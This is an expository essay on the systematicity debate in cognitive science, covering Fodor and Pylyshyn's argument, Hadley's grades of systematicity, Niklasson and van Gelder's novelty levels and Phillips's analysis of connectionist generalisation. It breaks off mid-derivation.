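# Hadley's grades of systematicity and Bodén's semantic systematicity: why behavioural definitions of systematic generalisation resist formalisation

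## Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument and the networks it was aimed at

Systematicity means that being able to understand some sentences or thoughts comes with being able to understand structurally related ones. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn introduced the term in 1988, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, as part of an argument that neural networks could not serve as a theory of the mind. In the 1990s the computer scientist Robert Hadley turned the idea into graded tests for networks that learn language. Mikael Bodén and Lars Niklasson responded with their own test, in which a word's content depends on the contexts where it appeared in training. These definitions are behavioural because they refer only to a system's training and to what the system does afterwards. Anyone applying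 them must make decisions about grammar and meaning that the definitions do not settle, and later writers have tried to replace those decisions with mathematics.

### The grammar of a three-word sentence

In "John loves Mary", "loves" and "Mary" form a unit, the verb phrase "loves Mary", which joins with "John" to make the sentence. Linguists call such units constituents, whether they are single words or phrases. "John" and "Mary" belong to the same syntactic category, noun phrase (NP). A syntactic category is a class of expressions that a grammar treats alike. "Loves" is a transitive verb (Vt), a verb that takes an object.

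A phrase-structure rule states which constituents may make up a larger one. Two rules are enough for "John loves Mary": S → NP VP (a sentence may consist of a noun phrase and a verb phrase) and VP → Vt NP. With "John" and "Mary" as the only noun phrases and "loves" as the only transitive verb (Vt), the rules generate four sentences: "John loves Mary", "Mary loves John", "John loves John" and "Mary loves Mary". Fodor and Pylyshyn write the same pattern in a single step, as NP Vt NP.

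A word's syntactic position is the place it fills in this structure. "John" is in subject position and "Mary" is in object position. A word's semantic role is the part that the person or thing it names plays in the situation. John is the agent, the one who does the loving, and Mary is the patient. The subject is often the agent, but in "Mary is loved by John" the subject, Mary, is still the patient.

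### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn's own example was "John loves the girl". With Mary in the girl's place, their argument runs as follows.

1. Abilities come in structurally related groups. Nobody understands "John loves Mary" without also understanding "Mary loves John", and nobody can think only one of the two thoughts.
2. This is no accident, and a theory of the mind has to explain it. The pattern must follow from the basic design that the theory ascribes to minds. A design that merely permits the pattern does not explain it.
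3. Structured symbols explain it. If the thought that John loves Mary is a mental symbol with parts for John, for loving and for Mary, then a mind that can build this symbol already has everything it needs for the thought that Mary loves John.
4. Networks that lack structured symbols do not explain it. Such a network may have a state that represents John loving Mary and no state that represents Mary loving John.
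5. So the mind, at the level where its states represent the world, is not a connectionist network.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that neurons may well form a network that implements a symbol-processing mind, much as circuits implement a computer program. They recommend that connectionists see their work as a study of this implementation.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argue for the first premise by comparing native speakers with people who rely on a phrase book. A traveller who has memorised only one line might be able to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never in this position. Fodor and Pylyshyn call a mind with such isolated abilities "punctate" and hold that none exists. They extend the claim to animals without language, arguing that an animal that can learn to pick the picture where the square is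 larger than the triangle should also be able to learn to pick the one where the triangle is larger. They admit that this is an empirical matter but are "prepared to bet" on it.

The fourth premise depends on how a network's states get their content. Suppose a network represents John's loving Mary by switching on three features, which the modeller has labelled "John-agent", "loves" and "Mary-patient". The features themselves have no parts, even though their labels appear to, and the network would run in the same way under any other labels. Only the shared word "John" in the modeller's labels connects "John-agent" with "John-patient", so a network could easily have one feature and lack the other.

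Goodale and Mascarenhas write in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) that much of the field accepted this part of the argument. Even Paul Smolensky, a leading opponent, agreed that systematicity follows almost automatically from using symbols and takes ingenuity to get from a network. He proposed a special class of networks that bind a word's vector to a vector for its role by taking their tensor product (every number in one vector multiplied by every number in the other), which gives the network something like constituents.

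### Productivity and compositionality

Productivity is the capacity to understand and produce an unlimited number of sentences. The four-sentence grammar above is systematic but not productive. It becomes productive if a verb phrase may also consist of "thinks that" and a sentence, because the grammar then generates "Mary thinks that John loves Mary", "John thinks that Mary thinks that John loves Mary", and so on without end. Fodor and Pylyshyn believed that human language is productive. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland did not think that productivity was essential to human thought, and pointed to the trouble people have with sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". An argument from systematicity avoids that dispute because it needs only short, ordinary sentences.

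*Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) uses the usual definition of compositionality, taken from the linguist Barbara Partee, on which the meaning of a complex expression is determined by the meanings of its parts and the way syntax combines them. Fodor and Pylyshyn need the more specific claim that a word contributes roughly the same meaning to every sentence in which it occurs. If "loves" changed its meaning whenever "Mary" came first, understanding "John loves Mary" would be little help in understanding "Mary loves John". Idioms lack this consistency, so someone who knows the words "kicked" and "bucket" may still not know that "kicked the bucket" can mean "died".

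Systematicity does not follow from compositionality alone. Suppose a grammar had two kinds of noun phrase, one for subjects, with "John" as its only member, and one for objects, with only "Mary". It would still build sentences out of meaningful constituents, but it would generate only "John loves Mary". The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa concluded more generally that compositionality does not entail any systematic relations between representations, as *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. Goodale and Mascarenhas, who defend the 1988 argument, grant that a symbol system can be rigged in this way, but they answer that the rigged rules are more complex and would need some special motivation, so symbol systems are systematic "by default". This is reasonable, but English itself splits a category like this for pronouns, with "he" before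 the verb and "him" after it. Whether a grammar is systematic by default therefore depends on which categories it starts with.

### Examples in place of a definition

Fodor and Pylyshyn describe systematicity as an "intrinsic" connection between the ability to understand some sentences and the ability to understand certain others, and they use examples to show which others they mean. In *Classicalism and Cognitive Architecture*, Van Gelder and Niklasson (1994) complain that Fodor and Pylyshyn's paper contains no clear and precise definition and that its main text cites no empirical literature for the claim that cognition is systematic. They reconstruct the claim as a schema: for every organism O and every performance t of some cognitive type, there is a set M of "structurally related" performances, and O is capable of all the performances in M and of no others. No prediction follows from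 the schema until someone specifies which performances belong in M.

Van Gelder and Niklasson used modus tollens, the inference from "if A then B" and "not B" to "not A", to show how much depends on that choice. If M contains every inference of this form, whatever A and B are about, then a mind that works on the form of its symbols should manage all of them or none, limits of memory and attention aside. But in a 1983 experiment by Kern, Mirels and Hinshaw, only 41% of a group of scientists recognised the inference as valid when it was stated in abstract letters, against 69% of another group who saw it in concrete sentences about, for instance, a terrier and apples. One could instead choose M to fit such data, and people would be systematic by that standard, but a theory of structured symbols would no longer predict the pattern. Fodor and Pylyshyn can attribute the abstract failures to limited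 resources, so the figures do not refute them. But the figures show that "structurally related" has at least two readings, and that the 1988 argument holds under only one of them.

The schema also leaves open how an organism acquired its abilities, because it only relates one ability to another at a given time. A woman who has heard both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" a thousand times satisfies it as well as one who has heard only the first. As Vegner and colleagues put it, Fodor and Pylyshyn defined a relation between competencies, and Hadley restated it as a property of systems that learn. The restatement was natural because the networks that connectionists offered in reply all acquired their abilities through training.

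### How the networks work

A connectionist network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each unit adds up the activity that reaches it and becomes more or less active as a result. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit excites or inhibits the next. The network stores lasting information only in these weights. Activity enters at the input units, usually passes through a layer of "hidden" units, and leaves at the output units.

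To train a network, the experimenter gives it an example from the training corpus, the sentences or formulae set aside for training, and compares its output with the correct one. The backpropagation algorithm then works back from the output units, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. After many thousands of these steps, the experimenter stops adjusting the weights and tests the network on examples from outside the corpus.

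Words have to enter the network as patterns of numbers. In a localist encoding, each word has its own unit: "John" might be 100, "Mary" 010 and "loves" 001. Any two words then differ to the same degree, so the encoding doesn't represent "John" as more similar to "Mary" than to "loves". In a distributed encoding, words are patterns over shared units, so similar words can have similar patterns. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) applied this to letters, coding b as 101001, d as 101101 and a as 010011, with each digit standing for a feature such as "consonant" or "voiced". The codes for b and d differ in one digit, while those for b and a differ in four. Much of what a network learns about b therefore carries over to d before the network is trained on d. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the distinction between localist and distributed encodings mattered little to their argument, since a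 pattern spread over many units can still lack meaningful parts, but it matters a good deal when testing generalisation.

Elman's paper also introduced the simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time. Besides input units, it has context units, which hold a copy of the hidden units' activity from the previous step. When the network reads "loves" in "John loves Mary", its hidden units receive the code for "loves" together with their own activity from when the network read "John". Elman trained such networks to predict the next item. In one experiment he generated a random string of the consonants b, d and g and replaced each b with "ba", each d with "dii" and each g with "guuu". After 200 passes through the sequence, the network predicted the vowels well. It could also predict when a consonant would come next, but not which one, because the consonants were in random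 order.

Hadley (1992), in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, describes networks that Elman trained on 10,000 simple sentences. They learned, in essence, to predict the syntactic category of the next word, such as a noun after "John loves". The linguist Mark Steedman points out in *Connectionist and Symbolic Representations of Language* that the trace of earlier words fades quickly in the context units, so in practice such a network is closer to a device for guessing parts of speech from nearby words than to a grammar.

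Recursive auto-associative memory, or RAAM, encodes a tree as a vector of fixed length from which the network can recover the whole tree. Jordan Pollack described it in *Implications of Recursive Distributed Representations*, published the same year as Fodor and Pylyshyn's paper. One half of the network, the compressor, combines two vectors of a fixed length into one of the same length. The other half, the reconstructor, turns that vector back into the original two. To store "John loves Mary", the compressor first combines "loves" and "Mary" and then combines the result with "John". The reconstructor reverses these steps until it reaches single words. Pollack trained both halves together, with the original vectors as the correct output. As Steedman notes, the trainer supplies the finished tree, so a RAAM does not discover the structure of a sentence.

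### How new is a new sentence?

Pollack then used these vectors in a test that seems directly relevant to the dispute. He trained a second network to turn the vector for a tree of the form (LOVED X Y) into the vector for (LOVED Y X). His four names gave sixteen possible trees. The network trained on twelve of them and got the other four right. Mark St. John and McClelland trained a different network to assign roles such as agent, action and patient to the words of a sentence. Their vocabulary of ten nouns and ten verbs, each verb in an active and a passive form, allowed 2,000 sentences. The network trained on 1,750 of them and interpreted 97% of the remaining 250 correctly.

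Results of this sort looked to many connectionists like counterexamples to Fodor and Pylyshyn, because they thought a network that handles sentences it has never met must have picked up the structure behind them. Hadley argued against them from the same premise. If success with new sentences is evidence of systematicity, the degree of systematicity it shows depends on how new the sentences are. The sentences in these tests were not very new. In Pollack's test, each name fills the X position in four of the sixteen trees and the Y position in four. Unless he happened to hold back exactly the four trees with one name in one position, the second network had been trained on every name in both positions.

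A network might be trained on a corpus that contains "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John", then tested on the missing sentence. If the corpus also contains "Mary loves Pat" and "Pat loves John", "Mary" has already appeared as a subject and "John" as an object, so only the combination is new. If "Mary" has appeared only after the verb, the network must process a familiar word in a new position. Hadley asked how new a sentence has to be before success on it counts as systematic.

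## Hadley's weak, quasi- and strong systematicity

Hadley distinguished weak, quasi- and strong systematicity. A network's degree of systematicity depends on how much the new sentences it can handle differ from those in its training corpus. Hadley thought finer distinctions were possible, but that these three degrees were enough for comparing networks with people.

### The three definitions

A corpus of four sentences is enough to illustrate the definitions:

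1. John loves Mary.
2. Mary loves Pat.
3. Pat loves John.
4. John knows that Mary loves Pat.

Sentences 1 to 3 are simple. Sentence 4 contains another sentence, "Mary loves Pat", which linguists call an embedded sentence.

The definition of weak systematicity requires a "representative" training corpus, in which every word occurs in every syntactic position that the grammar allows for it. The toy corpus meets this condition because "John", "Mary" and "Pat" each occur both as subject and as object, and each verb occurs in the one position open to it. The test sentences must be new, contain no new words, and be syntactically isomorphic to training sentences, meaning that they have the same structure. "Mary loves John" is a suitable test, since only the combination of words is new. A network that successfully processes such sentences is at least weakly systematic. Hadley says "at least" because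 the network might also manage harder sentences that nobody has tested it on.

Quasi-systematicity concerns embedded sentences. Clause (a) of its definition requires the system to be capable of weak systematicity. Clause (b) requires it to successfully process new sentences that contain an embedded sentence, where the whole sentence and the embedded one each have the same structure as sentences in the corpus. Clause (c) requires that, whenever the system succeeds with a word in an embedded sentence, some simple sentence in the corpus has that word in the same position. "Pat knows that Mary loves John" fits this definition. The whole sentence has the structure of sentence 4, and the embedded part has the structure of sentence 1. "John" never occurs in an embedded sentence in the corpus, but it is the object of a simple one, "Pat loves John".

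Clause (c) limits what the system can do, because Hadley is defining a system that exhibits *only* quasi-systematicity. Such a system must be trained on "Tom" as the object of a simple sentence before it can handle "Tom" as the object of an embedded one. A system that didn't need this training would violate clause (c), so a more capable system is not automatically quasi-systematic as well.

A strongly systematic system must be (i) capable of weak systematicity and (ii) able to correctly process simple new sentences containing a word in a position it never filled in any simple or embedded training sentence. Testing this on the toy corpus requires removing sentence 1. "Mary" then occurs only as a subject, in sentence 2 and inside sentence 4, so "Pat loves Mary" puts it in a new position. But without sentence 1 the corpus is no longer representative, so clause (i) requires separate training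 on a corpus such as the full one. Read literally, the definition therefore applies to a network design and a training method, and a single trained network cannot satisfy it.

### Representative corpora and successful processing

Hadley's condition for a "representative" corpus requires only that a word occur at least once in each permissible position, whereas the term usually means that a sample has roughly the same proportions as the whole. Christiansen (1994), in *Infinite Languages, Finite Minds*, points out about his own version of the definitions that if "Mary" is an object even once in training, the object position is no longer new for "Mary". A corpus of a million sentences could have "Mary" as the subject in thousands of them and as the object in one, and it would still count as representative for that word. The condition also depends on a list of permissible positions, which Hadley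 does not supply. Frank, in a later paper, takes the positions of a noun to be subject and object.

Hadley uses "successfully processing" to mean "recognizing or interpreting". Recognising a sentence means treating it as part of the language, while interpreting it means assigning it a meaning, and the definitions accept either. They also set no minimum score. Phillips, in *Are feedforward and recurrent networks systematic?*, adds the requirement that a network do better than chance. If a network has five possible answers and the experimenter takes its most active output unit as its answer, it will be right about 20% of the time without having generalised.

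Success is harder to define for a network that predicts the next word. Christiansen trained one on a language without articles and made sure that "boy" never occurred in a conjunction such as "John and boy". When he gave it "John and boy", it correctly predicted that a plural verb could follow. After "John and", though, it hardly predicted "boy" at all, only nouns that had occurred in conjunctions during training. Hadley did not see how this could count as success at that position. Christiansen replied that a child who had never heard "boy" in a conjunction would presumably not predict it there either. Both views are compatible with the phrase "successfully processing", but they lead to different verdicts on the same network.

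### Changes in the wording

In the 1992 paper, strong systematicity requires success only with simple new sentences, and Hadley remarks that a system never exposed to embedded clauses could still qualify. Niklasson and van Gelder (1994), in *Can Connectionist Models Exhibit Non-Classical Structure Sensitivity?*, quote a stricter 1993 text in which the system must process "novel simple sentences and novel embedded sentences" with words in new positions. The quotation shows that Hadley had added embedded sentences by 1993, a year before the date Phillips gives. The 1994 wording, which Christiansen quotes, requires "a variety of" such sentences. If sentence 1 is missing from the toy corpus, "Pat loves Mary" is a sufficient test under the 1992 wording, but the later wordings also require a sentence like "John knows that Pat loves Mary".

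*Strong Semantic Systematicity from Unsupervised Connectionist Learning* (Hadley and Hayward, 1995) then tightened the conditions on training by requiring that a "significant fraction" of the vocabulary be missing from some positions in the training corpus, so a gap for one noun was no longer enough. This requirement is part of the definition of semantic systematicity, which also requires the network to assign meanings to the new sentences.

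These changes affected whether particular networks counted as strongly systematic. Phillips (1994), in *Strong Systematicity within Connectionism*, presented a network that answered questions about three-word sentences, including sentences with nouns in new positions, and called it strongly systematic. Hadley and Hayward objected that the claim needed qualification because the network could not process embedded sentences. That objection would not have applied under the 1992 wording.

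The distinction between weak and quasi-systematicity also changed. Christiansen argues that the original definitions do not separate them. In clause (c), Hadley treats the object of an embedded sentence and the object of a simple sentence as the same position, so "Pat knows that Mary loves John" has no word in a new position, and weak systematicity already covers it. Requiring test sentences to have the structure of training sentences doesn't help, because sentence 4 supplies the structure. Hadley responded, in a personal communication that Christiansen quotes, by revising the definition of weak systematicity. The training corpus now had to present every word in every position "at all levels of embedding" found in training or testing. This restores the difference, since the toy corpus never has "John" inside an embedded sentence and so no longer qualifies as representative. Christiansen notes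 that Hadley left quasi-systematicity out of another 1994 paper. Niklasson and van Gelder replaced the whole scheme with six levels of their own.

Anyone applying the definitions today therefore has to choose a version. Vegner and colleagues, who use the 1994 scheme to classify modern test sets, conjecture that weak systematicity gives no productivity and that strong systematicity gives full productivity. The first claim holds, at least on the 1992 wording, because the test sentences must have structures that already occur in training. The second does not follow from any of the wordings. A network could meet the 1992 definition without handling any embedded sentences. The later versions require some embedded sentences, but not sentences with more levels of embedding than those in training. Hadley and Hayward report their network's success with deeper embedding as an additional result.

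### Evidence that people are strongly systematic

Hadley needed to compare networks with people, because a low grade of systematicity counts against networks as models of the mind only if people reach a higher one. Fodor and Pylyshyn had said nothing about training, so Hadley could only say what they would "presumably" require. Phillips (1994), however, holds in *Connectionism and Systematicity* that Fodor and Pylyshyn clearly meant that cognitive systems are at least strongly systematic.

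Hadley's evidence starts with children in the weeks before they begin to combine words, when they learn nouns rapidly, often through "What's that?" games. He cites a 1974 study by Katz, Baker and Macnamara as showing that children can understand such a noun in a sentence within minutes of learning it. He also says that children at this age can often obey simple commands that contain a word in a position where they have never heard it. Once they begin to combine words, they produce combinations that make sense, in patterns nobody has taught them.

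In Hadley's example for older children, a mother at a zoo tells her daughter Susie to look at the otter. Susie asks what an otter is, and her mother points and says "this is an otter". Soon afterwards Susie says "this otter is chasing the other one". She has never heard "otter" as the subject of a sentence, but she can use it as one because she has worked out what it means. According to Hadley, most adults can do the same with a word they have picked up in a single conversation, and can use it in embedded sentences too.

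The story of Susie is invented, but there is a good general reason to think that people do this with nouns. In *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*, Elman cites an estimate that children hear between 10 and 30 million words by the age of three, but he considers it almost certain that they do not hear every word in every position. The larger a person's vocabulary, the more words they have met only a few times, and anyone who uses such words freely must be extending them to new positions. Elman, whose work Hadley criticised, agrees with Hadley on this point.

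Verbs are a harder case. Elman describes children as "enormously conservative" and cites work by Michael Tomasello and others, according to which children build up categories such as "noun" and "verb" gradually. Naigles (2002) notes that infants who speak little or not at all are good at picking out abstract patterns in speech and similar sounds, but that studies of how toddlers use language have found little or no evidence of general patterns. The evidence from adults is more favourable to Hadley. Perek and Goldberg (2015) taught participants an artificial language and found that they tended to use verbs in constructions where they had not encountered them, especially if they had seen some verbs, even a minority, in more than one construction. A further experiment suggested that this was not simply because participants had failed to learn which verbs went with which constructions. Hadley's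 definition uses the term "words" without specifying which kinds, so nouns alone can satisfy it. The claim that people are strongly systematic is well supported in that sense, but it goes beyond the evidence if it is meant to cover the whole vocabulary at every age.

Some of Hadley's evidence also falls short of his own definition. Strong systematicity requires *correct* processing, but the early word combinations he cites are, as he says, often ungrammatical by adult standards. They do support the more modest conclusion he draws from them, that young children depend less on syntactic context than a weakly systematic network does.

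Susie is also hard to compare to a network because she can see the otter and knows what animals do, while Elman's networks received only strings of words. Hadley reports that Katz, Baker and Macnamara made a strong case that young children tell proper nouns from common nouns mainly by knowing which things are individuals and which are members of a class, and much less by whether an article comes before the word. Hadley concludes that young children understand what words mean much better than they understand their syntactic roles. Christiansen similarly notes that experimenters had to provide a great deal of context and meaning to get children to use a newly learned nonsense word, such as "pilk", in a new construction.

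Phillips adds that researchers cannot control what people know before an experiment or what strategies they use, so it is hard to say exactly how far human generalisation goes. He suggests settling for a lower bound that people certainly reach, and rejecting any type of network that falls below it. Strong systematicity for nouns in simple sentences is a reasonable lower bound.

### St. John and McClelland's network

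St. John and McClelland held back 250 of their 2,000 possible sentences for testing. To work out what degree of systematicity the network showed by succeeding on them, Hadley asked whether any word might have been missing from one of its positions in the training corpus.

He answered by counting sentences. Every sentence consisted of a noun, a verb form and a noun. There were ten nouns, so each was the subject of a tenth of the sentences, or 200. For a noun never to have been a subject in training, all 200 of those sentences would have to be among the 250 that St. John and McClelland set aside, and that noun would be the subject of 80% of the test sentences. The same holds for objects, and for verbs if active and passive forms are counted together.

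Hadley calls this "extremely unlikely". If the choice was random, each sentence had a one-in-eight chance of landing in the test set, so on average about 175 of the 200 sentences with a given noun as subject would end up in the training corpus. The probability that all 200 landed in the test set is less than one in 10<sup>180</sup>. Christiansen observes that Hadley seems to treat the active and passive forms of a verb as different positions. In that case only 100 sentences contain a given form, but the probability is still less than one in 10<sup>90</sup>.

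The argument depends on the choice having been random. St. John and McClelland did not say that it was random for this test, so Hadley inferred it from remarks elsewhere in their paper. He found support in their explanation that the task required generalisation because "some agents were never paired with certain objects". This describes new combinations of words, as in a test of weak systematicity.

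They ran a second test, on 400 sentences, to see whether the network could generalise on the basis of meaning. They trained it on 350 and tested it on the other 50, which this time they said they had chosen at random. Hadley reached the same conclusion by analogy, without repeating the count. The analogy holds even for fairly rare words. If a word filled some position in only five of the 400 sentences, the probability that all five were in the test set would be about one in 39,000.

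Hadley also objected to the correct outputs that St. John and McClelland used in training. These were structured descriptions of situations, which paired each role, such as agent or patient, with the thing that filled it. A learner who already has such descriptions can represent situations compositionally before it learns any language. Hadley therefore thought that St. John and McClelland, by using them, had conceded one of Fodor and Pylyshyn's main claims, that thought requires structured representations. The remaining question was whether the network had discovered the structure of the *sentences*. Hadley agreed that it had, to the degree that weak systematicity involves, and called even this "no small feat".

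### Elman's networks

Hadley examined two of Elman's experiments on predicting the next word. In one, every sentence had only two or three words. After training, Elman found that the patterns of activity in the hidden units formed clusters corresponding roughly to nouns and verbs, with subgroups such as animate nouns and transitive verbs. Hadley accepted that this indicated some systematicity, but he concentrated on the other experiment because it was the only one in which Elman explicitly tested for it.

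In that experiment, Elman used sentences with relative clauses, such as "boy who sees dog chases cat", and trained the network in four phases. He first trained the network on a sequence of 10,000 simple sentences, repeated five times. He then raised the share of sentences with relative clauses to 25%, 50% and finally 75%.

The vocabulary had ten nouns and twelve verbs. Even if every verb could occur both with and without an object, the language would have only 10 × 12 × 10 = 1,200 simple sentences with an object and 10 × 12 = 120 without one. The first phase had more than seven times that many sentences in total. Hadley concluded that the network had very probably been trained on every word in every permissible position before its first relative clause. The later phases did not change his conclusion, because every arrangement of nouns and verbs that could occur in a relative clause seemed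 to have occurred already in a simple sentence.

This count depends on how often each word occurs. If all ten nouns are equally common, each is the subject of about 1,000 of the 10,000 sentences, and it is practically impossible for a noun never to appear in one of the positions. Such gaps can easily occur when some nouns are very rare. Elman later designed a language of 1,030 possible sentences in which some nouns had low frequencies. He calculated that a random sample would need about half a million sentences to be likely to include all 1,030, and he easily found a sample of 1,000 sentences in which "boy" was never a direct object. Hadley's conclusion about the earlier experiment is therefore highly probable rather than certain, and it assumes that no noun was extremely rare. Christiansen, who defended connectionist models of language, agreed that Elman's network had met all words in all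 positions by the end of training.

It is less clear that Elman's network is weakly systematic rather than quasi-systematic. The count covers simple sentences and doesn't establish that every noun also occurred in every position inside a relative clause. Hadley's revised definition of weak systematicity requires this too, so Christiansen points out that the network might be quasi-systematic. Hadley also complained that Elman did not say whether the test sentences had more levels of embedding than the training sentences. Success with deeper embedding would have been an important sign of human-like generalisation.

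### Training conditions

Hadley doubted that the way either network learned could help explain how people learn. St. John and McClelland's network needed more than 300,000 training steps before it began to master the passive. The correct outputs it was trained on also marked whether each sentence was active or passive, and it is difficult to see how a child could learn this by watching the event. Elman's network received an unbroken stream of thousands of complete, grammatical sentences, whereas children hear pauses, fragments and mistakes. No one gives children simple sentences first and then adds relative clauses in fixed proportions.

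These are reasonable doubts about the networks as models of children, but they don't affect the grades. Hadley defines the grades by which words occurred in which positions in the corpus, not by how many times or in what order a network went through it. Two networks could receive the same grade even if one needed a thousand times as much training as the other.

### The wider audit

In a longer 1994 paper, Hadley extended the review to six models. According to Phillips, these were the two already discussed, Pollack's RAAM, Smolensky's tensor-product system, a model by the philosopher David Chalmers, and an earlier one by McClelland and Alan Kawamoto. Hadley found no clear demonstration of strong systematicity in any of them. Niklasson and van Gelder summarise his verdict as quasi-systematicity at best, and Hadley and Hayward say that "in all probability" none of the six was strongly systematic.

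None of the six models had been built to show strong systematicity, as Phillips acknowledges. The modellers had mostly not withheld words from particular positions during training, so their results could not show whether the networks could use words in new positions. The audit ruled out these networks as counterexamples to Fodor and Pylyshyn, but did not show that such networks were incapable of strong systematicity.

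Phillips gives two grounds for Hadley's verdicts. The first is that the training corpus probably contained every word in every position. The second is how the modeller encodes the words. In Chalmers's model, as Phillips describes it, all words of the same class share a feature. Suppose "Mary" has never been an object in training but "John" and "Pat" have. Whatever the network has learned about the noun feature in object position will then apply to "Mary" as well. Through this encoding, the modeller has supplied the syntactic category that the network was supposed to learn.

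## Tests of strong systematicity and the role of the input encoding

In 1994 Niklasson and van Gelder presented a network they had designed to reach Hadley's strong grade, and it made no errors on the test. Hadley still called it a borderline case, partly because of the code the network received for a symbol that was not in its training data. Phillips later argued that networks of the usual kinds fail such tests unless the codes for their words already resemble one another. Both criticisms raise the question of how much information about a word an experimenter may build into its code before the word's position in a test sentence stops being new.

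### Six levels of novelty

Niklasson and van Gelder replaced Hadley's grades with six levels, which they considered simpler and more comprehensive. Each level describes how the test sentences differ from the training corpus. The examples below assume a corpus of three sentences, "Mary loves Pat", "Pat loves John" and "John knows that Mary loves Pat", in which "Mary" is never an object.

- Level 0, no novelty: every test sentence occurs in the corpus, such as "Pat loves John".
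- Level 1, new formulae: the sentence is new, but each word has occurred in the same position before, as in "Mary loves John".
- Level 2, new positions: at least one word stands where it never stood in training, as in "Pat loves Mary".
- Level 3, new constituents: at least one word never occurred in training at all, as in "Pat loves Sue".
- Level 4, new complexity: the sentence has a different depth of embedding from every training sentence, as in "Pat knows that John knows that Mary loves Pat".
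- Level 5, new constituents at new complexity: a word that never occurred in training stands in a sentence of a new depth, as in "Pat knows that John knows that Mary loves Sue".

These levels do not correspond to Hadley's grades. Level 1 resembles weak systematicity, but it concerns only the positions that words occupy in the test sentences, while Hadley wanted training to cover every permissible position of every word. Level 2 is the closest to strong systematicity, but a network could reach it on simple sentences like "Pat loves Mary" alone, whereas the 1993 wording of Hadley's definition also requires embedded sentences. Levels 4 and 5 have no counterpart among Hadley's grades. Niklasson and van Gelder acknowledge that a network could satisfy any one of their levels without being strongly systematic.

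They nevertheless believed that level 3 was harder to reach than Hadley's strong grade, because an unknown word should be harder for a network to handle than a known word in a new position. This is plausible, but the known word can also be harder. Thousands of sentences without "Mary" after a verb give a network some evidence that "Mary" doesn't belong there, but no such evidence about an unknown word such as "Sue".

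### Rewriting formulae with an unseen symbol

The experiment used propositional logic. "If p then q", written p→q, is equivalent to "not p or q", written ~p∨q, and the network had to convert each form into the other. The part before the main connective was p, q, r or s, and the part after it was either one of these symbols or a small formula such as (q∨r). Four symbols can form 16 implications and 16 disjunctions, so there were 4 × (4 + 16 + 16) = 144 pairs of equivalent formulae, and 288 inferences counting both directions. Of these, 3 × (3 + 9 + 9) × 2 = 126 did not contain s, and the other 162 did.

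The network was a RAAM attached to a second network, which turned the vector for a formula such as p→(q∨r) into the vector for ~p∨(q∨r). Niklasson and van Gelder trained the two together, so errors in the transformation also changed how the RAAM represented formulae. They found that training them together made the network generalise somewhat better.

They trained the network on the 126 inferences without s. It then correctly performed all 162 inferences with s. All five runs, each from different random starting weights, gave this result. This satisfied their level 3.

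To test Hadley's strong grade, they included s in the training corpus but removed every inference in which s stood to the left of a connective, as in s→q or p→(s∨q). After training on the remaining 168 inferences, the network performed all 288 correctly, including the 120 it had not trained on, and again did so in all five runs.

The network could do this because the code for s was not arbitrary. Niklasson and van Gelder wanted to give the network exactly one piece of information about s, that it was a proposition symbol. They thought it unreasonable to expect a network to handle a symbol about which it had no information, just as a person could not use the word "zork" properly without knowing whether it was a noun or a verb.

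Niklasson and van Gelder produced the codes for the symbols with a separate RAAM, which they trained on a small classification scheme. In this scheme p, q and r were propositions, "→" and "∨" were connectives, and both kinds were symbols. Each item started with its own pattern of two active units out of 22, with no overlap between items. The RAAM learned to compress an item together with its class, and the compressed vector for p and "Proposition" became the code for p in the main experiment. For the level 3 test, after all training was over, they gave the RAAM a new pattern for s, paired with "Proposition", and used the resulting vector as the code for s.

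As Phillips explains, the connections from the units reserved for s still had their random starting weights, but s shared a component with p, q and r, and the network had learned to process that component. The scoring also made the test easier, because Niklasson and van Gelder identified each output symbol by finding the closest code in a list that included the code for s. The network's output only had to be closer to that code than to any other.

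Phillips reports in *Constituent similarity and systematicity* (2000) that Hadley objected to the use of these markers for every symbol, old and new. Hadley also objected that the network had trained on all the other symbols in all their combinations, and that the code for s happened to lie between the codes for known symbols. Niklasson and van Gelder's analysis of a smaller version of the task supports this last point, since the formulae containing s fell between those containing p and q. They replied to Hadley that they had shown what was possible in principle, and that the exact degree of generalisation was an empirical matter. The experiment shows that a network can apply a learned transformation to a new symbol if the symbol's code identifies its category, but not how a network would discover the category, which is the part of the problem that interested Hadley.

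### Localist codes and untrained weights

Phillips removed this kind of help by using localist codes. He studied the simplest structured object, an ordered pair such as (John, Mary), in which the first person loves the second.

Suppose a feedforward network has to reproduce the pair it receives, and one of its output units stands for "Mary as object". If "Mary" is never an object in training, the correct value for this unit is zero in every training example. A unit that always stays off then fits the data perfectly, and the training data contain no information about when it should switch on. More examples of the same kind don't help. The unit might still respond correctly to "Mary" as an object, but only because of lucky starting weights.

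A simple recurrent network has a better chance of generalising to new positions, since it uses the same input and output units for every position, at different times. Phillips trained one to read two names and then repeat them in order, using five names, one of which never came second in training. After training on 200 randomly drawn pairs, the network reproduced that name perfectly in second position. With 50 pairs, it was right 76% of the time if its most active output unit counted as its answer, and 36% of the time if every unit had to be close to its correct value. Phillips found that the network seemed to work like a queue, storing and retrieving each name through the same weights.

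He then changed the task slightly so that, after reading two names, the network had to produce either the first or the second, depending on a question. With 20 hidden units, the network learned the training examples perfectly in all ten runs, but it never correctly produced the name that was new to second position.

The reason is a small piece of algebra. Suppose a single unit had to signal that the answer is "Mary". Let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the activity that the two questions add to this unit, and let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the activity that the stored pair adds when "Mary" is first or second. The unit must exceed its threshold *t* only when the question matches Mary's position:

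*q*₁ + *m*₁ > *t* and *q*₂ + *m*₁ < *t*

*q*₁ + *m*₂ < *t* and *q*₂ + *m*₂ > *t*

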